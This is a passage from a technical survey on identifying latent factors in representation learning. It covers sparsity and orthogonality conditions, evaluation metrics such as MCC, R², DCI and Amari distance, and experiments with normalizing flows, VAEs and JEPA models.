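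The theorem requires two assumptions about the mixing function. *Structural Diversity* requires each latent to have a different dependency footprint, which is the set of observed variables it affects. Footprints may overlap, and one may lie inside another. *Functional no-cancellation* applies to each observed variable's partial derivatives with respect to the latents that affect it. No fixed weighted sum of these derivatives may be zero in almost every state, unless all the weights are zero. The table shows the effect of these assumptions when z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians.

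| Mixing function | Active entries, true latents | Active entries, 45-degree blends | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁ + z₂², x₃ = z₂ | 4 | 6 | Footprints overlap but differ |
| x₁ = z₁ + sin z₂, x₂ = z₂ | 3 | 4 | One footprint lies inside the other |
| x₁ = z₁ + ½ sin z₂, x₂ = z₂ + ½ sin z₁ | 4 | 4 | Footprints are identical |
| x₁ = z₁ + z₂, x₂ = z₁ − z₂, x₃ = z₁ | 5 | 4 | Effects cancel |

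The count cannot separate the latents if both affect the same two variables, as in the third row. In the last row, the footprints differ, but the count selects the wrong latents because one blend has no effect on x₁ and the other has none on x₂. Linear mixing always violates no-cancellation if some observed variable depends on more than one latent.

Under these assumptions, every rotation with the smallest count recovers the true latents up to order and sign. The proof compares each candidate rotation with the true latents.

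1. Without cancellation, the footprint of a blend is the union of the footprints of the latents it contains.
2. Because a rotation is invertible, one can assign each candidate latent a different true latent that it contains.
3. Replacing each candidate with its assigned latent cannot raise the count, since a union is at least as large as each of its parts. The true latents therefore have the smallest possible count.
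4. Suppose a rotation with blends has the same count. The footprint of each blend then equals that of its assigned latent. Among the true latents in the blends, choose one whose footprint contains no smaller footprint of another. The blend assigned to it also contains another latent, whose footprint must lie inside the chosen one. It can't be smaller, so the two are identical, which Structural Diversity forbids.

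*DSReg* proves that Structural Diversity is strictly weaker than structural sparsity and several related conditions. For example, it allows lighting to affect every pixel, as long as no other latent does. This is an improvement, but it depends on the strong starting assumption that only a rotation is unknown. The sparsity count still cannot distinguish z₁ from z₁ + z₂ for the mixing function in the second row of the table. But replacing z₁ with z₁ + z₂ is not one of the rotations the method considers, because z₁ + z₂ is correlated with z₂.

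### Sparsity compared with orthogonality

Decorrelation and sparsity exclude different wrong answers. In every row of the table, the true latents and the blends are uncorrelated with unit variance, so a decorrelation penalty is zero for both. The sparsity count distinguishes them in the first two rows. In the second row, decorrelation excludes z₁ + z₂, but the sparsity count does not.

The orthogonal Jacobian condition of independent mechanism analysis (IMA) can also disagree with sparsity. In the first row, the effects of z₁ and z₂ have an inner product of 2z₂, so the true latents violate the IMA condition. The two waiting times from earlier sections satisfy it, because their effects on the observations, which are their sum and difference, are perpendicular. But each waiting time affects both observations, so a sparsity count would favour the sum and difference as latents, with two active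 entries instead of four. *DSReg* suggests that one could instead use the IMA condition to choose the rotation, and leaves open when each approach works.

The two-frame pendulum shows a milder disagreement. Take units in which angle and velocity have equal variance, and ignore damping and random pushes between the frames. If the arm can reach P pixels in each frame, the angle in the first frame affects 2P pixels and the velocity at that moment affects P, for a total of 3P, compared with 4P for 45-degree blends. The angle and velocity at the second frame also total 3P, so minimizing the count gives one of these two descriptions, either of which a physicist could use. The IMA condition instead allowed the angle halfway between the frames together with the velocity.

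The theorem does not guarantee this result, because the pendulum violates its no-cancellation assumption. Each pixel in the second frame depends on the first frame's angle and velocity only through the second angle, so its derivatives with respect to them are always proportional. The pendulum's dynamics also violate the assumptions of the LeJEPA theorem.

### The algorithm and its L1 penalty

The true Jacobian is unknown, so the practical algorithm estimates it in many small regions. It also replaces the count of nonzero entries, which isn't differentiable, with an L1 penalty, the sum of the entries' absolute values.

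1. Train the encoder, rescale its latents so that they are uncorrelated with unit variance, and freeze it.
2. Choose the observed variables to use, either the raw observations or fixed features of them, and sample a set of data points as anchors.
3. For each anchor, find its k nearest neighbours in the latent space. Fit a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients) from differences in the latents to differences in the observations. This gives a matrix B that approximates the local Jacobian.
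4. Find the rotation R that minimizes the L1 norm of BRᵀ, averaged over the anchors.
5. Return Rẑ.

The number of neighbours, k, must exceed the number of latents, d, because each regression estimates d slopes. The paper recommends k = 1.5d. The algorithm does not train a decoder, although each regression is a small linear model of the observations. It also leaves the encoder unchanged, so a user can apply it to an existing model.

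The L1 penalty favours sparse rows because a rotation preserves the length of each row of B. A row (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, but after a 45-degree rotation the norm is 1.41. Unlike the count, the penalty depends on the strength of each effect. Let x₁ = z₁, x₃ = z₂ and x₂ = 2(z₁ + z₂) plus a slight curvature that prevents exact cancellation. The true latents have four active entries and the blends have six, so minimising the count selects the true latents. The L1 penalty selects the blends instead, because one blend captures nearly all of the strong effect on x₂, which lowers the norm from about 6 to about 5.66.

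The identifiability theorem covers the exact count of nonzero Jacobian entries, not the L1 penalty. *DSReg* acknowledges that the two can select different rotations, although in its tests the penalty usually did about as well as a thresholded count. When the Jacobians are estimated, the count needs a threshold anyway, because estimation error makes almost every entry nonzero.

The L1 penalty also has an advantage over the exact count in scenes with moving objects. If two balls move over the same field, each affects every pixel of it at some time. Their positions along a given axis then have identical footprints, so the exact count cannot separate them. At any moment, though, the balls usually occupy different pixels. The L1 penalty uses the Jacobian at each anchor separately, so it can detect this difference, much as state-dependent graphs do for the puck on the two-part floor.

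## How recovery is scored on synthetic benchmarks

The theorems in the previous sections describe models that fit the data perfectly with unlimited samples. To measure how closely a trained model recovers the true latents, researchers use synthetic data. They draw latents from a known distribution, pass them through a known mixing function, train a model on the resulting observations alone, and compare its latents with the true ones.

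In a typical experiment, Simon and colleagues drew 3, 6 or 9 latents, either independent or dependent, and mixed them with conformal maps or with more general orthogonal ones. They trained normalizing flows with and without an orthogonality penalty, 30 times per setting, giving 720 models in total. They also checked that all the models fitted the data about equally well. This matters because identifiability theorems only cover models that fit the data, so a low score from a badly trained model is not evidence against a theorem.

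Most papers report recovery as a single number. Joshi and colleagues surveyed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was the main metric in 25 of them, R² in 9 and DCI in 2.

### The main metrics

The MCC is the average absolute correlation between true and learned latents, under the one-to-one matching that makes this average largest. With Pearson correlation, the score is 1 only if each learned latent is a linear function of one true latent. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it also gives 1 for any increasing or decreasing function, which suits theorems that allow nonlinear rescaling. A third variant uses the randomized dependence coefficient, which measures correlation between random nonlinear functions of the two variables, but it also gives high scores to functions that lose information, such as z².

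R² is the share of each true factor's variance that a linear probe, a regression on all the learned latents, explains on held-out data, averaged over the factors. Any invertible linear mixture of the factors scores 1, so R² tests for linear identifiability but cannot show whether the latents separate the factors. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) follows the usual practice of reporting MCC for component-wise recovery and R² for recovery of a group of latents as a whole. Neither metric tests for recovery up to rotation, which would require checking that the fitted matrix is orthogonal.

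DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It also uses a probe, but records how important each learned latent is for predicting each factor. For one learned latent, let p be its importances for the K factors, scaled to sum to 1. Its disentanglement is

Dᵢ = 1 − H(p)/log K,

where H is the entropy. This is 1 if the latent matters for only one factor, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score, DCI-D, is a weighted average over the learned latents. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's importances across the latents, and informativeness is the accuracy of the probe.

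*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) adds a score called explicitness to disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest probe already reaches the best accuracy. The paper proves that perfect scores on the other three together identify the factors up to order and a nonlinear rescaling of each one. If the simplest probe is linear, perfect informativeness and explicitness identify the factors up to a linear map. If disentanglement and completeness are also perfect and the latents have unit variance, only order and sign remain undetermined. The results that use disentanglement and completeness require as many learned latents as factors, and importances that are zero exactly when the probe ignores a latent.

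The nonlinear Amari distance of Gresele and colleagues uses derivatives instead of correlations. It is calculated from the matrix of partial derivatives of the learned latents with respect to the true ones. Each row and each column contributes the sum of its squared entries divided by its largest squared entry, minus 1. These contributions are added up and averaged over the data. The distance is zero only for component-wise recovery, with any rescaling. Values above zero are harder to interpret because they depend on the units of the latents. Computing the distance also requires the derivatives of the true mixing function, and *Supervised Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Multi-Trial Source Separation* (2025) notes that the linear version of the distance is only suitable for simulations for this reason.

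The table shows the scores of four encoders for two independent standard Gaussian factors, with unlimited data. DCI-D uses the weights of a linear probe as importances.

| Learned latents | MCC, Pearson | MCC, Spearman | Linear R² | DCI-D | Amari distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2z₁ and −z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z₁³ and z₂³ | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| z₁ + ½z₂ and ½z₁ + z₂ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
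| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Pearson MCC is higher for the encoder in the third row, which mixes the factors, than for the one in the second row, which separates them perfectly. Taken alone, the third row's MCC of 0.89 would suggest that the factors are nearly separate, while its DCI-D of 0.08 would suggest that they are almost completely mixed.

As in the first section, the 45-degree blends score 0.71, although each mixes the two factors equally. Rotating two independent factors of equal variance by an angle φ gives a Pearson MCC equal to the larger of |cos φ| and |sin φ|. A score of 0.71 is therefore the lowest possible for a rotation of two factors, and it does not mean that the model has recovered 71% of them. The minimum depends on the number of latents. With four factors, a rotation that blends all of them equally scores 0.5.

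### The same mixture with correlated factors

Suppose again that each learned latent is its own factor plus half of the other, ẑ₁ = z₁ + ½z₂ and ẑ₂ = ½z₁ + z₂, but that the two factors now have correlation ρ. Each learned latent's correlation with its own factor is

(1 + ½ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ).

For independent factors this is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. For ρ = 0.9 it is 1.45/√2.15, or 0.99. The encoder mixes the factors the same way in both cases, but the MCC rises from doubtful to nearly perfect. When the factors are highly correlated, z₂ is almost a copy of z₁, so adding half of it to z₁ hardly changes the ordering or spacing of the values. The metrics in the table that do not rely on pairwise correlations stay the same, with a linear R² of 1, a DCI-D of 0.08 and an Amari distance of 1.

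The formula comes from Joshi and colleagues, who also state that the MCC of a linear mixture approaches 1 as the factors become perfectly correlated. This is true of most mixtures but not all. One of the 45-degree blends is the difference between the factors, which correlates only weakly with either factor when the two are nearly equal. The MCC of these blends falls from 0.71 when the factors are uncorrelated to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9. Correlation between factors can therefore raise or lower the score.

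In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that linear mixtures of causally related factors get the maximum MCC of 1, but by the formula above, the score only approaches 1 in the limit. Their criticism of R² is stronger. They trained a model whose first latent should measure only z₁, in a simulation where z₁ is related to z₂ and z₃. The R² for predicting each factor from that latent was 0.998 for z₁, 0.75 for z₂ and 0.80 for z₃. The latent did not encode z₂ or z₃, but they could be predicted this well from z₁ alone.

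Yao and colleagues propose a test, T-MEX, that takes these relationships into account. For each learned latent and factor, it checks whether the latent still depends on that factor once all the other factors are known. The score is the number of results that differ from the expected pattern. The well-trained model had an average score of 0.12 over 50 simulated datasets. When the researchers mixed z₂ and z₃ into its latent, the score was 2 every time, although the R² for z₁ was still 0.94. T-MEX depends on the statistical test it uses, and such tests need a lot of data.

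### Encoders constructed by hand

If a trained model gets a surprising score, the cause may be the model or the metric. Joshi and colleagues remove this ambiguity by not training any encoders. They compute the "learned" latents directly from the true factors with formulas of their choice, so they know what each encoder has recovered and can attribute any wrong score to the metric. Most experiments use 5 factors, 1,000 samples and 5 random seeds. A good metric, in their view, should have four properties:

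- Its score for a given encoder should not depend on how correlated the factors are.
- It should give a perfect score to an encoder that keeps all the independently varying factors, and a lower one to an encoder that loses any of them.
- Surplus latents should not change the score if the encoder identifies the same factors equally well.
- Latents that have nothing to do with the factors should score about zero.

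None of the metrics they tested has all four.

For correlated factors, the MCC of mixed encoders reached 0.97. The gap between mixed and unmixed encoders narrowed as the correlation increased, and this bias was stronger with more factors. DCI-D fell to nearly zero with even moderate mixing, which Joshi and colleagues count as an error because the encoder still holds all the information. That seems too harsh, since DCI-D is meant to measure separation and the factors are mixed. The low score would be an error only if someone read it as lost information. R² was stable, as it should be for linear mixtures.

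The study measures mixing by the condition number of the mixing matrix, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, and treats a value of 1 as no mixing. But rotations also have a condition number of 1, so the 45-degree blends count as unmixed. The reported trends with condition number are therefore weak evidence about rotations, the ambiguity that matters most for orthogonality constraints.

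### Dropped factors and the resistor

Joshi and colleagues next removed latents from an encoder that had recovered ten factors perfectly. The MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one latent left, because it averages only over factors matched to a latent. Dividing the summed correlations by all ten factors would give 0.1 instead. For independent factors, R² was close to the fraction of factors retained.

According to a proposition in the paper, DCI-D approaches 1 however many factors are missing, but in the experiment it declined steadily. The difference may come from how importances are scaled. Eastwood and colleagues scale each factor's importances to sum to 1, so a missing factor counts as much as any other and lowers the score. In the proposition, a missing factor's importances instead shrink to zero, so the factor drops out of the average.

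Losing a latent does no harm if the others determine it. In the resistor circuit from the first section, two physical laws connect the temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR.

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the material's resistance responds to temperature. Only two of the four quantities can vary freely, so an encoder that returns just T and I loses no information. An unsupervised model is not given these laws, so it might equally well return all four quantities, or a different pair such as R and V. A benchmark that lists four factors and requires four latents would give the two-latent model a lower score just because it describes the same system differently.

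Probe-based scores can sometimes stay high when the missing factor is redundant in this way. When one of ten factors was the cube of another, dropping it left R² and DCI-D near 1. For Gaussian factors, a linear probe explains 60% of the cube's variance, so the average R² is 0.96, compared with 0.90 when an independent factor is dropped. But when the dropped factor depended on two others, the scores were no better than after dropping an independent factor. For example, a linear probe explains none of the variance in the product of two independent factors with mean zero, so dropping that product also gives an average R² of 0.90.

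Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current metric can detect redundancy involving several factors. This may be too general, because a sufficiently flexible probe could learn to multiply two latents. The paper describes its R² probe as linear in one place and nonlinear in another, which makes the result hard to interpret. The size of the effect also depends on the system. For example, a copper wire's resistance changes by only about 4% over 10 degrees. Within that range, voltage is almost a linear function of current and temperature, so even a linear probe would recover the voltage nearly perfectly.

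T-MEX has a different problem with the circuit. It tests whether a latent depends on voltage once temperature, resistance and current are known, but voltage can't vary when the other three are fixed. The test therefore can't detect the dependence, even for a latent that measures only voltage.

### Surplus latents

Models often have more latents than the system has factors. For example, an encoder may represent an angle by its sine and cosine so that the latents don't jump when the angle passes from 360 degrees to 0. Both latents are then needed to determine the angle. The MCC matches each factor with only one latent, so encoders of this type, with two latents per factor, scored about 0.85. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over ten latents, the MCC fell to about 0.65, although the factors remained fully recoverable. DCI-D stayed near 1, which is correct because each latent still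 depended on only one factor.

DCI-D was unreliable on linear mixtures because its score increased with the number of latents. A mixed encoder scored about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor and about 0.80 with ten, even though every latent still blended the factors. Someone comparing a small model with a large one could mistake this for better disentanglement. R² fell sharply for encoders with extra nonlinear latents. The only extra latents that left every metric unchanged were linear copies of latents that already matched a single factor.

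### Random latents

The last test replaced the learned latents with random numbers. Matching picks the largest of many chance correlations, so the MCC is always above zero in a finite sample. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of about 0.3 with one latent for every ten samples, and 0.83 with one for every two. Held-out R² stayed near zero, and DCI-D was moderately inflated.

They recommend distrusting the MCC whenever the number of latents m exceeds a tenth of the number of samples n. But their own estimate of the chance score, √((2 ln m)/n), depends mostly on n. With 4,096 latents and 8,192 samples, m is well above a tenth of n, but the estimated chance score is only 0.05. With the same number of latents and 400 samples, it is 0.20.

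The score of 0.83 therefore applies only to very small samples. The accompanying calculation implies ten latents and about 20 samples, but even those numbers don't explain a score that high. At that sample size, the largest of ten chance correlations averages only about 0.43, and the matching can't do better than that on average. The direction of the effect is right, but the exact values are doubtful, so it is safer to compute the chance score for one's own benchmark than to look it up.

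Successive frames from a dynamical system are not independent samples, which makes chance correlations larger. If a true latent and an unrelated learned one each have a correlation of 0.9 with their own next value, their chance correlation over 1,000 frames is as large as it would be over about 105 independent samples. A baseline that draws fresh random numbers for every frame would understate this chance correlation. A better baseline pairs the true latents of one trajectory with the learned latents of another, which keeps the slow changes but removes any real relationship.

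### How much depends on the probe

R² and DCI scores depend on both the encoder and the probe. Eastwood and colleagues tested several representations of photographs of a robot arm, including the raw pixels and the output of a β-VAE, a type of VAE designed for disentanglement. Changing the probe reversed the ranking of these two. With a random forest as the probe, raw pixels had a DCI-D of 0.84 and the β-VAE 0.39. With a small neural network, raw pixels scored 0.22 and the β-VAE 0.46.

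A linear probe can also succeed when the encoder has learned nothing. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied linear probes to a network trained to build molecules and to an identical network with random weights. The untrained network's scores were within 0.036 of the trained one's for every chemical property tested; for drug-likeness, the two scores were 0.581 and 0.586. The input features and the architecture already made these properties easy for a linear probe to predict. A comparison with random latents would not have revealed this, because random latents contain no information about the input.

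*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) gives a general reason why a high R² from a linear probe shows that the factors can be decoded, but not that the representation is a linear mixture of them. With a wide enough set of random nonlinear features, a linear probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the input, even if most of the variance in the features is unrelated to the factors. One remedy is to also regress the representation on the true factors and check how much of its variance they explain. This concern is greatest for wide representations. If there are only as many latents as factors, a perfect linear R² does imply linear identifiability.

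### A testing protocol

The following steps guard against most of these errors.

1. Write down which grade of identifiability the theorem promises, how many quantities in the system can vary freely, and how many latents the model has. If some factors determine others, score a set of freely varying ones and report the rest separately.
2. Check that the model fits held-out data before scoring its latents. None of these metrics tests the learned transition, so a dynamical model also needs a separate test of its forecasts.
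3. Report Spearman MCC together with held-out linear R². For independent factors and equal numbers of latents, a high R² with a low MCC suggests a linear mixture, and a high MCC with a low R² suggests separate but nonlinearly rescaled factors. If both are low, a nonlinear probe can show whether the information is still there.
4. Add the nonlinear Amari distance if the derivatives of the true mixing function are available. If they are not and the factors are correlated, use T-MEX with a large sample.
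5. If the simulator allows it, score the encoder on test data with independently drawn factors, even if the training data were correlated. In the worked example, this would bring the MCC back down from 0.99 to 0.89. The encoder may perform worse on combinations it has never seen, so report both scores.
6. Compute every metric for random latents with the same number of dimensions and samples, and for an untrained copy of the encoder. For time series, also use latents from the wrong trajectory.
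7. Test the metrics themselves on the benchmark's own factors, using encoders built by hand. A perfect copy of the factors should score 1, and a random rotation of them shows how high a mixed encoder can score.
8. Train with several seeds and report the spread as well as the average. In one of the image benchmarks of Simon and colleagues, the DCI-D of a β-VAE averaged 0.53 over ten seeds with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a single run could have supported almost any conclusion.

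## Experiments with and without an orthogonality constraint

One can find out what an orthogonality constraint contributes by training two models that differ only in the constraint and scoring both against known factors. Simon and colleagues did this with the 720 normalizing flows mentioned in the previous section. They trained half of them only to maximize the likelihood of the data and added the IMA contrast to the loss for the other half.

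Simon and colleagues drew the independent latents uniformly from a cube. To make dependent ones, they passed Gaussian noise through an untrained flow and typically mixed in 25% uniform samples so that every combination of values could occur. The simpler mixing functions were conformal. For the more general ones, they grouped the latents in blocks of three. In each block, they used two latents as, for example, polar or elliptic coordinates and the third as a height or an angle of rotation about an axis. They then applied conformal maps within and across the blocks.

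The penalty substantially raised the MCC and lowered the Amari distance, often to nearly perfect values. It worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. The table gives means and standard deviations for six independent factors. It includes two models without the explicit penalty, an ordinary VAE and a β-TCVAE, which is a VAE with an extra penalty on dependence between latents.

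| Model | MCC, Spearman | DCI-D | DCI informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without the penalty | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Flow with the penalty | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.89 ± 0.13 | 1.00 |
| VAE | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.96 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 ± 0.08 | 0.68 ± 0.17 | 0.97 |

An MCC of 0.71 is about what a random rotation would give, so it isn't evidence of partial success. If one rotates six independent factors at random, each learned latent's largest correlation with any factor averages 0.70, and a one-to-one matching can't average higher. The unconstrained flows kept nearly all the information about the factors, but the directions of their latent axes were random.

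Every true mixing function in this experiment had an orthogonal Jacobian by construction. The result shows that the penalty can recover nine mixed variables when the data meet the orthogonality assumption, but it is not evidence that real video frames meet it.

One weakness in the link to the theorem is that a high MCC does not rule out false solutions that are close to the true one. In the earlier example of a ball on a square field, the wrong coordinate w has a correlation of 0.985 with the true coordinate y when positions are evenly spread. The Amari distance is a better check here because it would not be zero for this false solution.

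Simon and colleagues also added a loss that keeps points near the edge of the latent domain from leaving it, which requires some prior knowledge of the domain. They added it because some flows fitted the data well but folded the latent space onto itself, so that it was nearly orthogonal locally but distorted overall. They attribute the lower MCC with nine latents to such failures. They write that the method can succeed without this loss but gets stuck more often. Part of the improvement may therefore come from information about the edges, which the proof also relies on heavily.

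A smaller set of experiments supports the idea that the domain's shape affects how precisely the factors can be recovered. With conformal mixing and a known latent domain that was not a cube, the constrained flows recovered the factors up to the rotations and reflections that leave the domain unchanged. An inversion also leaves one crescent-shaped domain unchanged, and training on it produced two different solutions, as the theory predicts.

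### Taking the constraint out of a VAE

Simon and colleagues also ran the opposite test on a β-VAE, whose diagonal Gaussian noise already favours orthogonality. They replaced this noise with noise from a normalizing flow, which can take almost any shape, and otherwise kept the architecture and training the same. They used the datasets dSprites, which contains images of simple white shapes, and 3DShapes, which contains images of an object in a coloured room.

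*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) reports an older experiment with a smaller change. Rolinek and colleagues kept the noise Gaussian but let its components be correlated. They scored disentanglement with their own adaptation of the mutual information gap, which compares how much information the two most informative latents contain about a factor.

| Experiment | Data | Diagonal noise | Unrestricted noise |
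|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, DCI-D | dSprites | 0.188 ± 0.097 | 0.098 ± 0.031 |
| Simon and colleagues, DCI-D | 3DShapes | 0.535 ± 0.303 | 0.184 ± 0.039 |
| Rolinek and colleagues, own score | dSprites | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.06 |
| Rolinek and colleagues, own score | Square, linear mixing | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.31 |
| Rolinek and colleagues, own score | Square, nonlinear mixing | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.42 ± 0.24 |

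Simon and colleagues used ten seeds per model. The difference is nearly three standard errors on dSprites and more than three on 3DShapes, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Results varied enough between seeds that a single pair of runs could easily have missed either difference. Other metrics changed less. The FactorVAE score on dSprites fell from 0.65 to 0.60, about one standard error.

Using a flow also changes more than the orthogonality. The noise is no longer Gaussian, the encoder has more parameters, and training may settle on a different balance between reconstruction and the prior. Simon and colleagues argue that the more flexible noise should have helped if independence were what mattered, because it lets the latents match the independent prior more closely. This argument is fair, but their scores measure disentanglement, not the angles between the Jacobian's columns.

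Rolinek and colleagues did measure the geometry. Their measure, distance to orthogonality, is zero when the decoder's most and least sensitive directions lie along the latent axes. On dSprites it rose from 0.76 to 1.73 when they allowed correlated noise, close to the 1.86 of a decoder with random weights. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE, those with a smaller distance tended to have higher disentanglement scores. The older experiment is the stronger evidence about the mechanism because it measured the geometry and made a smaller change to the model.

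*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024), a revised version of *Unpicking Data at the Seams*, repeated the comparison for linear VAEs on Gaussian data. Both kinds of model fitted the data and learned the correct variance in each direction, but only the models with diagonal noise aligned their latents with those directions. Allen counts this as disentanglement because the directions are statistically independent, but they need not be the original latents. If the true mixing is x = USVᵀz, where U and V have perpendicular columns of unit length and S is diagonal, the model learns the decoder US and returns Vᵀz, which is a rotation of the true latents whenever the columns of the true mixing are not perpendicular.

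### How much depends on the seed

Earlier work found a similar spread. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six training objectives, six regularization strengths for each and 50 random seeds. On average, the objective alone explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the objective and regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed.

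All six objectives were variants of the VAE with diagonal noise, so every model in the study had the implicit bias towards orthogonality, and the study can't measure the effect of that bias. It does show that the bias doesn't reliably produce disentangled latents, since chance differences between runs could outweigh the difference between good and poor settings.

Locatello and colleagues also could not find a way to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and the other quantities available during training had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Settings that did best on one dataset and metric did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and metric with a new seed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the metric also changed.

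They also found that, with most of the objectives, increasing regularization made the noisy latent codes less correlated but made the mean codes, which people normally use as the representation, more correlated.

### Stable features in photographs of faces

An explicit penalty might reduce this dependence on the seed. Galperin and Köthe tested this with entropy-ordered flows, which are normalizing flows trained with the IMA contrast as a penalty with weight λ. After training, the latents are ranked by how much the data vary along each. They trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, reduced to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour channels, which gives 2,352 latents. Computing the full contrast for each image would be slow, so each training step uses one randomly chosen column of the Jacobian per image. Training this way takes 2.5 times as long as training an ordinary flow.

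Galperin and Köthe compared two runs by finding the direction in which each latent changes the image and matching the latents of one run to those of the other. They called a latent stable if the squared cosine between the matched directions averaged at least 0.5, a value that corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

| Model | Stable latents per pair of runs |
|---|---|
| Flow, λ = 0 | 0 |
| Flow, λ = 0.01 | 4 |
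| Flow, λ = 0.1 | 25 |
| Flow, λ = 1 | 121 |
| Best VAE variant (32 latents) | 16 |

The increase from 0 to 121 is the clearest benefit of orthogonality on photographs so far, and longer training raised the number to 154. Held-out likelihood was also best at λ = 1, so the penalty did not reduce accuracy at this strength. At λ = 10 both stability and likelihood were worse again, probably because the one-column estimate became too noisy.

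But latents can have low contrast without being stable. A weight of 0.01 already removed most of the contrast, yet only four latents were reproducible. Stability also depended on the architecture, because a penalty on the angle between latents does little if the network can't easily rotate them. The flows contain twelve learnable matrices that can rotate the latent space between layers. In shorter training runs, flows with all twelve had 47 stable latents, flows with only the last one had 9, and flows with none had 3.

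Many of the stable features were also local, such as the direction of the eyes. The sparsest affected the equivalent of 3% of the pixels, although nothing in the loss rewards sparsity. To check that this did not come from the network's design, Galperin and Köthe shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. The flows learned the same features, as could be seen once the pixels were put back in place.

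Stability is still weak evidence that a latent is a true factor. PCA has 653 stable components by the same measure because its solution is nearly unique, but these components are not generally thought to be the causes of a face. The flow with λ = 0.1 had fewer stable latents than the flow with λ = 1, yet it scored higher on a measure based on labelled facial attributes (1.00 compared with 0.72). PCA scored 0.52 and the plain flow 0.00.

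The results on datasets with known factors are mixed. On 3DShapes, the flow with λ = 1 had a DCI score of 0.52, compared with 0.42 for β-TCVAE. On dSprites, the flow scored 0.07 and β-TCVAE scored 0.25. These tests compare the penalized flows only with VAEs, so they don't show how the penalty affects the DCI score of an otherwise identical flow.

### A JEPA with an orthogonal basis

The experiments so far used unordered data. Several 2026 papers on dynamical models also use the word "orthogonal", but for objects other than the Jacobian.

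Cui, Heng and Ouyang (2026), in *Orthogonal JEPA*, start from a standard JEPA and split the latent state z that it has to predict, which has d entries, into K parts. Each part is Bₖᵀz, where Bₖ is a learned matrix with d/K columns, and each has its own predictor. The loss is

L = L_pred + λ₁L_orth + λ₂L_fac + λ₃L_enc.

L_pred is the mean squared error of the predicted parts. L_fac and L_enc penalize latents that hardly vary, to prevent collapse. The orthogonality term is

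L_orth = Σₖ ‖BₖᵀBₖ − I‖² + Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖BᵢᵀBⱼ‖²,

which is zero when all the columns have unit length and are perpendicular to each other.

In that case the matrices together form one orthogonal matrix B. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so the combined error of the K predictions equals the error of a single prediction of z. Replacing B with any other orthogonal matrix, and transforming the predictions to match, leaves L_pred and L_orth unchanged. Only the variance terms and the limits of the predictors could favour one choice over another. The constraint makes the parts non-redundant as directions in latent space, but it does not determine the rotation, which the LeJEPA theorem also leaves undetermined. It also does not restrict how latents affect the observations.

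Cui and colleagues write that orthogonality separates directions but does not by itself imply independence, causal modularity or disentanglement. They call for probes or benchmarks with known factors.

Their closest approach to such a benchmark is a visual binding task. A readout has to identify from the latents where and how a simulated scene was changed, including combinations of place and change that were missing from its training data. Averaged over ten seeds, accuracy rose from 0.572 to 0.581 with one pretrained image encoder and from 0.483 to 0.490 with another. These gains are small, and the original encoders scored 0.569 and 0.484 without any JEPA training.

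The gains in planning were larger. The table gives average returns over three seeds for simulated robots, after training on 500 trajectories of random actions.

| Task | Standard JEPA | Orthogonal JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4.9 ± 12.6 | 45.1 ± 11.2 |
| HalfCheetah | −11.2 ± 0.8 | −8.5 ± 0.6 |
| InvertedPendulum | 18.1 ± 2.3 | 30.6 ± 3.8 |

The experiment used only three seeds, and none of the controllers is good, given that a controller in the standard InvertedPendulum task earns one point for every step it keeps the pole up, to a maximum of 1,000. The comparison also replaces one predictor with several when it adds the penalty, so the improvement may come from the extra predictors. The input was the simulator's own state, so it would have been easy to compare each latent with a true variable, but the experiment reports only the returns.

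### Separating known physics from a neural correction

Some models of dynamics combine an equation with a neural network that corrects it. *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) studies models in which the equation is also learned, as a weighted sum of terms from a library, such as θ, θ² and sin θ. An L1 penalty sets most of the weights to zero. The network may learn something the library could have expressed, which would leave the equation incomplete.

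Richter and Kilbertus show that penalizing the size of the network's output, a common remedy, can fail. Suppose the true dynamics are φ₁ + φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are orthogonal library terms of unit length. With an L1 weight of 0.2 and a size penalty of weight 1, the best solution gives each term a coefficient of 0.8, and the network adds 0.1 of each. This happens because the L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients and the network makes up part of the difference.

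OrthoReg instead penalizes overlap between the network's output and the library terms. For each term φⱼ, it averages the product of φⱼ and the output over the observed states, then squares that average. The penalty is based on the sum of these squares. When the sum is zero, the output and every library term are orthogonal as functions on the training data.

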